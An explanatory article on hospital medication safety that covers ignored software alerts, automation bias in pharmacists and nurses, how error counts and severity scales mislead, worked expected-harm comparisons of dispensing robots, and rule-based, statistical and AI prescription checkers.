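Something similar happened at DeKalb Medical, an American hospital. PSQH's *Cutting Overridden Medication Safety Alerts at DeKalb Medical* reports that a doctor ordered 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug whose usual maximum is 10 mg a day. The doctor had relied on another physician's mistake in the patient's file. The software warned the pharmacist, who missed the error anyway. The hospital's pharmacy director said that pharmacists can get so many false alarms that they override a real one.

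In a more recent case, De'Markus Page, a two-year-old with low potassium, died in March 2024 after treatment at a University of Florida hospital in Gainesville. According to his mother's lawsuit, a doctor had prescribed 1.5 millimoles of potassium phosphate per dose, but a later order left out the decimal point, making it 15. Too much potassium can stop the heart. The lawsuit alleges that the pharmacy's software flagged the dose as excessive, that staff did not act on the warning, and that the child's heart stopped after he received the drug. It also alleges delays in getting him breathing support, so the overdose may not be the only cause in dispute. These are one side's claims, and a court may find otherwise.

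If the allegations are correct, better error-detection software would not have helped much, because the machine had already detected the error. The same is true of the digoxin and amlodipine orders and of the overdose in San Francisco.

These cases could be classified as human or machine failures. Wachter told PSNet that when someone ignores an alert after 57 others that day, he considers the resulting harm to be caused by the technology, though many people would not. He has a point, because a system that warns about everything makes the important warnings unreasonably hard to spot. But this does not fully excuse the pharmacist in the digoxin case. A warning that a dose exceeds the daily maximum is more specific than most, and calling the doctor would have taken a few minutes.

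All these cases became known because they ended badly. They do not show how often an alert leads someone to correct an order. This must also happen, or there would be little reason to keep the alerts.

### Rare errors and reliable machines

Even without a flood of warnings, people are poor supervisors of machines that rarely fail. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and do the parts the designers could not automate.

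People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She also noted that a supervisor who no longer does the work gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. And if the machine makes decisions faster or from more information than a person can handle, the supervisor cannot check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

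AHRQ describes the same risk with medical AI. If a system is seldom wrong, clinicians may become less watchful over time and miss the few errors it makes.

This explains only part of what happened in San Francisco. The doctor and the pharmacist who approved the order had too much to look at rather than too little. Bainbridge's argument better fits the check that managers had removed, in which a pharmacist looked over the robot's output. Someone doing this would have seen thousands of correct packets for every wrong one, and managers had some reason to doubt that the check was worth a pharmacist's time.

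In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how an item's rarity affects whether people detect it. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. The researchers varied how often a tool appeared. The last two columns below apply their results to 10,000 images.

| Images with a target | Targets missed | Targets in 10,000 images | Number missed |
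|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5,000 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 1,000 | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 |

When targets were rare, the volunteers missed about four times as large a share of them. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no", and they gave that answer sooner.

The last column matters just as much for a hospital. Although people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, they miss fewer in total because there are fewer to catch. A robot that prevents most filling errors is therefore still an improvement, even if it makes the human check behind it less effective. But a hospital can't assume that a check that catches 80% of errors in a traditional pharmacy will still catch 80% after the robot arrives.

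Dangerous mistakes in hospitals can be rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment. British pharmacists in the EQUIP study found a serious or potentially lethal order error about once in 150 orders. In Kobe, after the robots arrived, people found one filling error in about 2,200 orders. We can't infer from Wolfe's miss rates how often people miss either kind of error, because judging a dose is a different task from spotting a hammer in a jumbled picture, and a strange dose may stand out more than a hidden tool.

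Researchers also disagree about what Wolfe's volunteers got wrong. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people take back an answer they had just given, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People in that experiment had often seen the target but pressed the usual button out of habit. This result is somewhat reassuring for a pharmacist who can reopen an order, but less so for a nurse, who cannot take back a dose.

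Regulators nevertheless rely heavily on human review. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what medical AI produces. It objects that this adds a supervisory job for people who are already short of time and attention. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, likewise warn against depending on human watchfulness to make AI safe. Such review had failed in the overdose at Wachter's own hospital, where the nurse, the pharmacist and the doctor were all supposed to be checking what the computer produced.

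### Following the machine's advice

The nurse in San Francisco was paying attention when she gave the tablets. Her mistake is closer to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, over other evidence. She had half a cup of tablets in front of her but gave more weight to the scan.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes another nurse who had to choose between a cabinet's screen and a handwritten entry in the medication record. She believed the screen and gave a high dose of insulin before checking further. The article also cites research by Kate Goddard and colleagues, who found that clinicians sometimes abandoned correct decisions because a computer gave them wrong advice.

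David Lyell and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated ordering system. The system sometimes gave correct warnings, sometimes gave wrong ones or failed to warn about a real error, and sometimes gave no warnings at all.

In the simplest cases, students missed 38.3% fewer prescribing errors when the system warned them correctly. When it failed to warn them, they missed 33.3% more than they did with no warning system, apparently because the silence reassured them. False warnings misled them even more often, and 65.8% of students acted on one in the simple cases. Harder cases and interruptions made no clear difference, so being busy was not the main reason for these mistakes.

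The students lacked the experience to know when a warning was silly, and no real patient was at risk, so experienced staff treating real patients might do better. The finding about errors that trigger no warning is the most relevant to a pharmacy. Software that checks doses can make people worse at catching the errors it doesn't cover, and a hospital that looks only at the errors the software catches will not notice this.

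Corey Lester's group at the University of Michigan has run similar experiments with pharmacists, using AI that recognises tablets from photographs. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues gave 30 pharmacists 200 pairs of pictures each. Each pair showed the prescribed tablet and what was in the bottle, and the pharmacist accepted or rejected the match. The experiment therefore tests accuracy checking but not clinical review.

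Each pharmacist did half the task alone and half with AI advice. For 15 of them, the AI showed only whether the tablet's colour, shape, markings and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a chart of how confident the AI was. The researchers chose the pictures so that the advice was wrong 21% of the time. These are the shares of decisions that the pharmacists got right:

| Contents and AI advice | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
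|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Pharmacists working alone accepted almost a fifth of the wrong drugs, close to the share of filling errors that pharmacists missed in Cina's hospital. Correct AI advice with a confidence chart cut that to about one in 25. Overall accuracy rose from 91.3% without AI to 93.1% with AI advice and the chart, and to 94.2% with AI advice but no chart, even though the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time.

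The second row shows the most dangerous situation, where the AI approves the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence chart protected pharmacists from this bad advice. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, making 30 decisions in each group. The pharmacists got 25 right with the chart and 23 without it. A difference of two could easily be chance, and so could the gap between either group and pharmacists working alone.

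The evidence for the opposite mistake is stronger, because each pharmacist met 16 cases in which the AI wrongly rejected the right drug. Working alone, pharmacists rejected 5.4% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI without a chart wrongly rejected one, they rejected it too 18.8% of the time. These mistakes waste time because someone has to recheck the bottle, but they don't give the patient the wrong drug. Pharmacists took longest over these cases, averaging 7.6 seconds with the chart and 9.3 without it, so they were not just accepting the AI's answer automatically.

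The pictures in the AI half of the task differed from those in the other half, so some of the gaps in the table may reflect easier or harder tablets. A larger problem for applying the results is that about a quarter of the bottles in the experiment held the wrong drug, whereas Lester and colleagues cite an error rate of 1.5% for community pharmacies. If Wolfe's results carry over, pharmacists at work would miss a larger share of errors. The experiment's AI was also much less accurate than the real model, which is right 98.5% of the time. A pharmacist using the real model would see it make a mistake only about once in 65 bottles and might come to rely on it more than the volunteers relied on theirs.

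The chart may have another drawback. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* that seeing the AI's confidence increased pharmacists' trust in it. That is desirable if they trust it more when it is right, but it would be harmful if the chart made them feel better informed without helping them spot mistakes.

In the same group's latest experiment, reported in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every AI-assisted check. A correct answer raised trust by about 3 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by about 16. At those rates, it would take five or six correct answers to restore the trust lost through one mistake.

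In the experiment, the AI gave only about four correct answers for each wrong one. The real model would give about 64, leaving plenty of time for trust to recover between mistakes. The swings in trust also became smaller as the pharmacists got used to the system. Trust fell most when the AI interrupted pharmacists who had decided correctly and told them to think again.

About 93% of the AI's mistakes in this experiment were confusions between tablets of the same colour and shape, which people also find hardest to tell apart. This limits how much safety a second check adds. If the AI misses 2% of wrong drugs and the pharmacist misses 20%, only 0.4% get past both when the two fail independently, but up to 2% could if they fail on the same look-alike tablets.

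After each AI-assisted check, the researchers told the pharmacists whether they and the AI had been right. Nobody does this in a working pharmacy. A pharmacist there looks again at a bottle the AI has rejected and sees if the rejection was a mistake, but may never find out that the AI wrongly approved one. Pharmacists at work will therefore tend to lose trust in an AI's warnings while continuing to trust its approvals.

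## Why a total error count cannot settle the comparison

A hospital that installs a dispensing robot usually records fewer medication errors afterwards, but its patients may not be safer. The total counts a missing strip of tablets and a fatal overdose as one error each, and it leaves out any errors that nobody found.

### How the method changes the count

In *Comparison of methods for detecting medication errors in 36 hospitals and skilled-nursing facilities* (2002), Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues tested three ways of finding errors in the same doses. Observers watched American nurses give medicines and compared what they saw with the orders, reviewers read the patients' charts, and the researchers collected incident reports. The study's pharmacists confirmed 457 errors in 2,556 doses.

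| Method | Confirmed errors found | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 300 | 11.7% |
| Chart review | 17 | 0.7% |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.04% |

The error rate based on incident reports alone was about 300 times lower than the rate the observers found, and the observers themselves missed a third of the confirmed errors. Most of these errors happened at the bedside, so the same ratios may not hold in a pharmacy. James and colleagues describe a small comparison at a mail-order pharmacy, where observers found 16 errors in 3,337 prescriptions and none appeared in incident reports. The comparison lasted only five days, and customers may not have known how to report a mistake.

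Reporting has not obviously improved since then. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues) compared audits with incident reports at two Australian children's hospitals between 2016 and 2020. Auditors found 11,302 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 36. Observers also saw 2,883 errors in giving medicines, 144 of which harmed a child, and nobody had reported any of these.

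Staff had not noticed most of the errors, so fear of blame can only partly explain why so few were reported. Of 40 prescribing errors that harmed a child, staff noticed seven and reported four.

Incident reports could still show which hospital is safer if every hospital missed the same share of its errors. But a study of two other Australian hospitals, described in Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, found no relationship between the number of reports and the actual error rate. ISMP's *Why “Benchmarking” Error Rates Is NEVER a Good Measure of Performance* advises against ever using error rates to compare organisations, and points out that the easiest way to improve a rate is to stop reporting. URAC, an American body that accredits pharmacies, nevertheless treats a lower reported rate of dispensing errors as better performance.

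New technology can also change how many errors staff notice. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, audited 35,260 orders at an Australian children's hospital that was replacing paper drug charts with electronic prescribing. They found 14.5 errors per 100 orders on paper and 11.7 a year after the change. Over the same period, the share of errors that staff noticed rose from 9.3% to 17.3%.

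Multiplying these figures gives the rate of errors that staff noticed, which rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 per 100 orders. If the hospital had counted only those errors, it would have concluded that errors had gone up by almost half.

Installing a robot can distort the count in the other direction. If managers dropped the accuracy check when the robot arrived, recorded errors would fall even if the robot picked medicines no more accurately than the staff did.

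### What counts as an error

In the 60 papers that James and colleagues reviewed, researchers used eight terms and 21 definitions for dispensing errors. One definition covered any departure from a perfect product, including typing mistakes on the label. Another covered only errors that people discovered and reported after the medicine left the pharmacy.

At one British teaching hospital, the error rate was 2.7% for mistakes staff caught inside the pharmacy and 0.02% for those discovered later. Either figure could be reported as the hospital's dispensing error rate, although the first is more than 100 times the second. Comparing a robot's errors after supply with a person's errors before the check could therefore make almost any robot look impressive.

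Published rates of errors that got past the pharmacy's own checks ranged from 0.08% to 24% among American community pharmacies. The lowest rate came from a highly automated mail-order pharmacy, and the highest from a study in which researchers posed as patients and took prescriptions to 100 pharmacies. Automation may explain some of this gap, but the studies also defined and looked for errors differently.

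An error rate also depends on its denominator. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry*, which compared two ways of entering orders into a computer, found an error rate twice as high per patient-day as per ordered medicine.

One wrong medicine was enough to make a whole patient-day count as an error, however many other medicines were right.

If a hospital changes its unit of counting when it installs a robot, its error rate can change even if the number of mistakes doesn't. Suppose staff make ten mistakes in 1,000 prescriptions of 30 doses each. The error rate is 1% of prescriptions, but if the hospital counts each mistake once and divides by doses, it is 0.03%. Of the 45 papers in James and colleagues' review that gave an error rate, only eight clearly explained how they had calculated it.

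Westbrook and colleagues show how much the choice of denominator can change a result about harm. They found 14 prescribing errors that had harmed a child when the hospital used paper, and 26 in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing, but the auditors examined more orders in the electronic period.

| Harmful errors | Paper | First 70 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 orders | 1.45 | 1.55 | up 7% |
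| Per 1,000 errors | 10.01 | 8.84 | down 12% |
| Per 1,000 patient-days | 2.66 | 3.10 | up 17% |
| Per 100 admissions | 0.79 | 1.13 | up 43% |

With so few cases, all of these changes could be due to chance. But the "per 1,000 errors" row is misleading even with a large sample, because a hospital can improve it by making more harmless errors. A parent would care more about harm per admission.

### How severity scales work

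Researchers try to separate trivial errors from dangerous ones by grading them. A widely used scale, running from A to I, comes from an American body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, or NCC MERP (2022). Aseeri, Banasser and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Medication Error Incident Reports at a Tertiary Care Hospital*, applied it to 624 reports from a Saudi hospital.

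| Category | What happened | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error | 202 |
| B | An error did not reach the patient | 230 |
| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm | 76 |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | 103 |
| E | Possible contribution to temporary harm that needed treatment | 6 |
| F | Possible contribution to temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay | 6 |
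| G | Possible contribution to permanent harm | 1 |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | 0 |
| I | Possible contribution to death | 0 |

NCC MERP classifies category A as no error, B to D as errors without harm, E to H as errors with harm, and I as death. By that grouping, only 13 of the 624 reports involved harm.

The scale grades errors by what happened to the patient, so it doesn't separate dangerous errors that were caught from trivial ones that were caught. If a pharmacist catches an order for a gram of lorazepam, the error goes into category B, and so does a box of tablets caught one strip short. A hospital comparing a robot with its staff needs to know which of those two errors each would have stopped.

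The letters also cannot be averaged. Category H ranks above G, but a patient in H whom doctors resuscitate may recover fully, while a patient in G may have a permanent injury.

People using the scale do not always agree. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 volunteers graded 27 cases. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged similar categories, leaving six, although the difference is uncertain with so few cases.

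One of the Saudi reports shows how hard grading can be. A doctor prescribed 2.5 mg of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, for a child. The pharmacy wrote 2.5 ml on the label, a volume that contained 12.5 mg, five times the prescribed dose. The child became very lethargic, and doctors put in a breathing tube. NCC MERP gives intubation as an example of treatment needed to sustain life, so this case should be in category H, but Aseeri and colleagues list no cases in that category.

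To give credit for intercepting an error, researchers have to judge what harm the error could have done. *Measuring the Severity of Prescribing Errors* (Garfield, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) found 40 severity scales in use, 30 of which graded potential harm. Only two of the 40 had acceptable evidence that raters agreed and that their grades matched real outcomes, and one of those needed four reviewers for each error. More than 40% of studies of prescribing error rates did not grade severity.

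### When the total and the danger move apart

Westbrook's trial also shows why grading errors is useful. The reviewers scored each error from 1 to 5 for potential harm and counted those scoring 3 or more as potential adverse drug events.

| Errors per 100 orders | Paper | First 70 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinical prescribing errors | 14.5 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| Potential adverse drug events | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

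The researchers adjusted these raw rates for the children's ages, differences between wards and patients, and, in the first 70 days, time trends. In those 70 days, the total error rate showed no clear change, but potential adverse drug events rose by 62%. After a year, the total was 36% lower than under the paper system, but potential adverse drug events were only 7% lower, which could be due to chance.

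The hospital's procedural errors, a separate category of faults in how an order is written, fell from 114 to 67 per 100 orders in the first 70 days. A total that combined them with clinical errors would have fallen by about a third while dangerous errors were increasing.

Wards switched to the new system in a random order, so the early result is stronger evidence than most before-and-after comparisons. The one-year result comes from a later sample with no concurrent paper group. The trial tested prescribing software, not a robot, but the same thing can happen with any machine that removes many minor errors and adds a few serious ones.

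A total can also understate an improvement. In Rotterdam, machine-packed doses and bedside scanning cut the total number of errors by about a fifth, but potentially harmful errors by about nine-tenths.

### Calculating expected harm

A better comparison multiplies the number of errors of each type by the harm they do, then adds up the results:

expected harm = sum over error types of [opportunities × error rate × (1 − chance of later interception) × average harm]

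An opportunity is an occasion when an error could happen, such as picking a dose. The interception term removes errors that somebody catches before the patient takes the medicine. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* describes economic models that use much the same inputs, plus the cost of treatment.

Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, used the first half of this calculation for the whole of England, multiplying opportunities by error rates at each stage to estimate 237 million medication errors a year. They judged that 72% had little or no potential for harm, so the total is a poor measure of danger without a breakdown by potential harm.

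Whether an error is caught before it reaches the patient can matter as much as how severe it is. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 reports from South Korea. Prescribing errors made up 89.5% of all reported errors but only 10% of the harmful ones, while dispensing errors made up 6.7% of all reported errors and 73.3% of the harmful ones. That works out to harm from about one in 200 reported prescribing errors, compared with nearly half of reported dispensing errors.

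In Korea, pharmacists catch prescribing errors before supply, whereas a dispensing error in a community pharmacy reaches the patient, so prescribing errors are not necessarily milder in themselves. Reporting probably exaggerates the contrast between the two, because pharmacists record the doctors' mistakes they catch every day but may learn of their own only when a patient comes back ill. In a hospital, a nurse can still catch a dispensing error before the patient receives the medicine.

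### A worked example

The table below compares hand-filling with a machine over a million doses. The 7,500 filling errors are based on Cina's hospital study, in which 0.75% of doses had errors that pharmacists missed. The other starting figures are invented, because nobody has measured them together.

| Per million doses | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Filling errors that leave the pharmacy | 7,500 | 10 (invented) |
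| Order errors that reach the filling stage | 500 (invented) | 500 (invented) |
| Order errors stopped during filling | 100 (invented) | 0 (invented) |
| Order errors that leave the pharmacy | 400 | 500 |
| Total errors that leave the pharmacy | 7,900 | 510 |

The machine cuts the total by 94%. To compare harm, let a filling error do one unit of harm on average and an order error do w units, and assume for now that nobody intercepts anything later. The machine does more harm if

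10 + 500w > 7,500 + 400w

which simplifies to w > 74.9. An order error would have to be about 75 times as harmful as a filling error for the hand-filling pharmacy to be safer.

The 400 order errors that neither machines nor people stop cancel out, so w applies only to the 100 that people alone stop. If those are mostly absurd overdoses, they could be much more dangerous than the average order error.

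A figure of 75 is still hard to meet. In Cina's study, 72 of the errors that pharmacists missed were serious or life-threatening, or about 510 per million doses. Even if all 100 order errors per million doses that people stopped were equally serious, the machine would prevent about five times as many serious errors as it let through.

The answer changes if the pharmacy was already very accurate. In Kobe, people found errors after supply in 0.015% of hand-picked orders. Treating that as a rate per dose gives 150 filling errors per million doses instead of 7,500. The totals are then 550 errors by hand and 510 by machine, and the threshold falls from 75 to 1.4.

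Kobe's figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so part of the gap between 75 and 1.4 comes from how the two hospitals looked for errors.

The invented 100 matters just as much. The threshold equals the number of filling errors the machine prevents, divided by the number of order errors that only people stop:

| Order errors that only people stop | Threshold with 7,500 filling errors by hand | Threshold with 150 |
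|---|---|---|
| 10 | 749 | 14 |
| 42 | 178 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 75 | 1.4 |

The middle row shows what would happen if staff noticed every overdose but no other order errors while filling. They would catch 8.4% of order errors, the share that were overdoses in EQUIP.

Elliott and colleagues' severity figures give a rough idea of w. They list 51.6% of hospital prescribing errors as moderate and 7.3% as severe, the same shares as in EQUIP. For hospital dispensing errors, the shares are 8.6% and 5.7%. If mild errors do no harm and a severe error is ten times as bad as a moderate one, the average prescribing error does 1.9 times as much harm as the average dispensing error. This ratio rises to 4.1 if severe and moderate errors are equally bad, and falls to 1.35 if a severe error is 100 times as bad.

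On those figures, the machine does much better than Cina's pharmacy, but it could be better or worse than Kobe's. The dispensing percentages are weak evidence, though. They exactly match 30, three and two errors out of 35, so the severe share may be based on only two cases.

Later checks also change the result. Suppose nurses scan every dose at the bedside, and the scanner catches 90% of filling errors but no order errors. The 7,500 filling errors become 750 and the machine's 10 become 1, so the threshold drops from 75 to 7.5. A hospital with good bedside scanning gains less from an accurate robot because the scanner would have caught many of the errors the robot prevents.

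How managers use the time the robot saves could matter more than any of this. If pharmacists spend it stopping another 100 order errors in clinical review, 400 order errors leave the pharmacy under either system. The machine then does less harm at any value of w, even against Kobe's baseline. If managers instead cut pharmacists' posts, and clinical review misses 100 more order errors than before, the threshold against Cina's pharmacy halves to about 37.

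### The errors that only one checker catches

Two checkers' totals also do not reveal whether one can replace the other. Suppose a pharmacist and a machine each check the same 100 dangerous errors. The pharmacist catches 80 and the machine 90. These invented figures show one way the results could overlap:

| | Machine catches | Machine misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist catches | 75 | 5 |
| Pharmacist misses | 15 | 5 |

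Replacing the pharmacist with the machine stops 15 errors that the pharmacist would have missed but lets through five that the pharmacist would have caught. If the 15 are slightly low doses and the five are tenfold overdoses, the replacement is probably a mistake. The 75 errors that both catch and the five that both miss don't affect that choice.

Suppose that, out of 100 errors, the pharmacist catches 80 and the machine catches 90. If the pharmacist catches five of the ten errors the machine misses, using both lets only five through. But the machine might instead catch the same 80 errors as the pharmacist and ten more. Ten errors would then get past both, and the pharmacist would catch nothing the machine missed.

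Few studies publish enough detail to fill in such a table. The trial of pharmacists and technicians checking syringes came close, but nobody knows how many errors both groups missed. If both missed the same 20 errors, each group's true miss rate was about 30%, roughly twice the rate calculated from the known errors.

### Whether two checks fail together

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that two checks miss. If the checks fail independently, the share that gets past both is m₁m₂. If they tend to miss the same errors, more get through:

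share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The square root is the product of their standard deviations, since a miss with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). For two checks that each miss 21%, as the pharmacists in Cina's study did, the results are:

| ρ | Share that both checks miss | Missed out of 1,000 errors |
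|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.1% | 11 |
| 0 | 4.4% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 127 |
| 1 | 21% | 210 |

A hospital that multiplied the two miss rates would expect 44 errors to get through. If ρ were 0.5, almost three times as many would get through.

Checks that rely on the same information are likely to fail together. When someone loads the wrong tablets into a robot, the bedside scanner relies on the robot's own barcode, so the two act as a single check for that mistake. In the San Francisco case, the doctor and the pharmacist also relied on the same information, because both were looking for the number 160.

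A negative ρ means that each check tends to catch what the other misses, which is a reason to pair a scanner with a person who knows the patient rather than with a second scanner. Dropping a check can also let through more errors than we would expect from its own record. Removing one of these checks raises the number of missed errors from 11 to 210 when ρ is −0.2, compared with from 127 to 210 when ρ is 0.5.

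### Errors that come in clusters

Two systems can make the same average number of errors and still differ in how those errors reach patients. Suppose staff picking by hand give 30 patients a year the wrong medicine, one at a time. A robot has a one-in-ten chance each year of a loading mistake that affects 300 patients, and otherwise makes no such errors. Both systems average 30 affected patients a year.

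A one-year study of the robot has a 90% chance of finding no errors, and researchers might conclude that the robot had eliminated them. In the other 10% of cases, the robot would look ten times worse than the staff. Neither result would be a good estimate of the long-run average.

Even a very large count can give false confidence. When a study finds no errors in n independent trials, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3/n. If a robot packs a million tablets correctly, the rule gives a limit of about three errors per million, but only if each tablet counts as an independent trial.

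But if the tablets came from 2,000 refills of 500 each, and one wrong bottle makes a whole refill wrong, there were only 2,000 independent chances to load the wrong drug. The highest plausible rate is then 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is 1,500 wrong tablets per million. This larger figure applies to loading mistakes in machines that hold loose tablets. A robot that scans every pack gets many more independent tests.

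It isn't obvious whether clustered errors are worse for patients than scattered ones. They are easier to trace, but 300 patients taking too much of a blood thinner could overwhelm a small hospital.

Errors can also cluster in one patient. Someone who takes a double dose of a blood thinner for two months, as a patient in Finland did, is probably in more danger than 60 people who each take a double dose for one day, but the count of wrong doses is the same. The average harm in the formula therefore has to reflect how long an error lasts.

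### When a lower count is good evidence

Counting errors is still useful. If errors of every type and severity fall, and later checks work as well as before, expected harm falls regardless of the weight given to each type. Kobe's results come close to this for filling errors, but the study did not measure whether more order errors reached patients.

A large fall in minor mix-ups is some evidence that dangerous ones have fallen too, because whether a wrong pick harms a patient depends partly on which drug was in the next box. A machine that prevents wrong picks should prevent the harmful ones too, unless staff still pick the most dangerous drugs by hand. This reasoning does not apply to order errors, which have different causes.

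A study also needs far fewer orders to detect a change in all errors than a change in injuries. At the error rates Westbrook and colleagues found in paper orders, a study would need about 290 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of all clinical errors, and about 31,000 in each group to detect a halving of errors that harmed a child. Both figures are minimums, because orders from the same ward or doctor tend to be similar, which raises the number needed.

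Few hospitals could run the larger study alone, but a single hospital could count the types of error most likely to hurt someone. For filling errors, these are mainly wrong drugs and wrong strengths, as in Cina's hospital. A trained observer can identify both without guessing what might have happened. For order errors, a hospital could plant tenfold overdoses among test prescriptions and record who stops them, before and after it installs the robot.

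## Software and AI that check the prescription itself

Software can now catch many of the prescription errors that a dispensing robot passes on. The simplest programs apply fixed rules, such as a maximum dose. Others flag orders that differ from what doctors usually prescribe for similar patients. The newest use a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to compare the order with the patient's details. In one 2026 test, a language model flagged every faulty prescription in the sample, while pharmacists working alone found just over half. But the sample contained no dangerous drug combinations, and software that misses few errors tends to flag many correct orders.

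### Fixed rules

A rule-based checker compares each order with rules that people wrote in advance. To check a dose, the software converts the order into a standard unit, such as milligrams per dose, and compares it with the maximum for that drug. Some rules also use the patient's age, weight or kidney function. To check for interactions, the software searches the patient's medicines for any pair on a list of harmful combinations.

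The San Francisco order for 38½ tablets of 160 mg each came to 6,160 mg, when the right dose was 160 mg. To catch this error, a rule only has to compare the converted dose with the drug's maximum single dose. A rule that checked the number the doctor typed, without the unit, would have missed the error, because that number was 160. The hospital's software warned of the overdose, but two people dismissed the warnings. A hospital can also make a rule block an order outright, but it then has to set the limit high enough to allow unusual doses that doctors intend.

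Rules are harder to write when the right dose depends on the patient. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, built a checker for blood thinners with 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug combinations. For some blood thinners, the right dose depends on why the patient takes them, so the software infers the reason from the diagnosis and the department. The inferred reason matched the documented one in 252 of 284 prescriptions (88.7%). For the rest, the software could have applied the wrong dose limit. Early trials also showed that it sometimes used outdated laboratory results or miscalculated how long treatment had lasted.

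Rules also produce many warnings. Jeong and colleagues cite research in which staff overrode 73% of alerts from South Korea's national checking system.

### Orders unlike those for similar patients

A statistical checker does not need anyone to write down a maximum dose. According to *Better medicine through machine learning*, it uses past orders to estimate how likely each dose is in a given context, and flags the ones that are very unlikely:

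flag the order if P(dose | drug, patient) < threshold

The expression on the left is the probability of that dose for that drug and that kind of patient. A higher threshold catches more errors but also flags more unusual orders that are correct.

An order for 38½ Septra tablets would stand out even without information about the boy, because hardly any past order would resemble it. The software would need the converted dose, just as a rule-based check would. Detecting smaller errors requires more information. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* criticises an earlier method for using only dose and frequency, not the patient's age and weight. One adult tablet is a common order, but it can be an overdose for a toddler.

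The method learns what doctors usually do, which is not always right. If a hospital's doctors habitually prescribe too little of a drug, the correct dose will look unusual. A program that examines each order separately also can't detect a needed medicine that was never prescribed.

Gordon Schiff and colleagues (2017) tested a commercial system of this kind, MedAware, by comparing its alerts with patients' charts. About three-quarters of the alerts were valid, and 75% of those, or a little over half of all alerts, were clinically useful. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a study at two Boston medical centres in which MedAware produced 10,668 alerts. The hospitals' existing software would not have generated 68.2% of them, which is good evidence that the method adds to what fixed rules flag.

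MedAware also interrupts people much less. When Segal and colleagues tried it in clinical practice, it raised 282 alerts for 78,017 prescriptions, about one in 277, and doctors changed or stopped 135 of the prescriptions.

The software probably missed many errors, because it raised so few alerts. At the EQUIP study's rate of about one serious or potentially lethal error in 150 orders, 78,017 prescriptions would contain roughly 510 such errors, so 282 alerts could not cover them all even if every alert were correct. This comparison is rough because the hospitals differ, but published studies offer little better evidence. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Those using outlier detection often reported that more than 75% of alerts were correct, but the studies did not systematically measure how many errors the software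 missed.

Other statistical models learn from examples of errors. Jeong and colleagues trained one on 75,200 orders for blood thinners, including 812 that had needed a pharmacist to intervene, and combined it with their rules. The software raises an alert if either the model or the rules flag an order. They tested the software at three hospitals, where at least two pharmacists reviewed every order.

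| Hospital | Orders | Alerts | Orders that needed intervention | Missed by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 966 | 310 | 82 | 0 |
| C, first test | 417 | 117 | 22 | 0 |
| C, second test | 31 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

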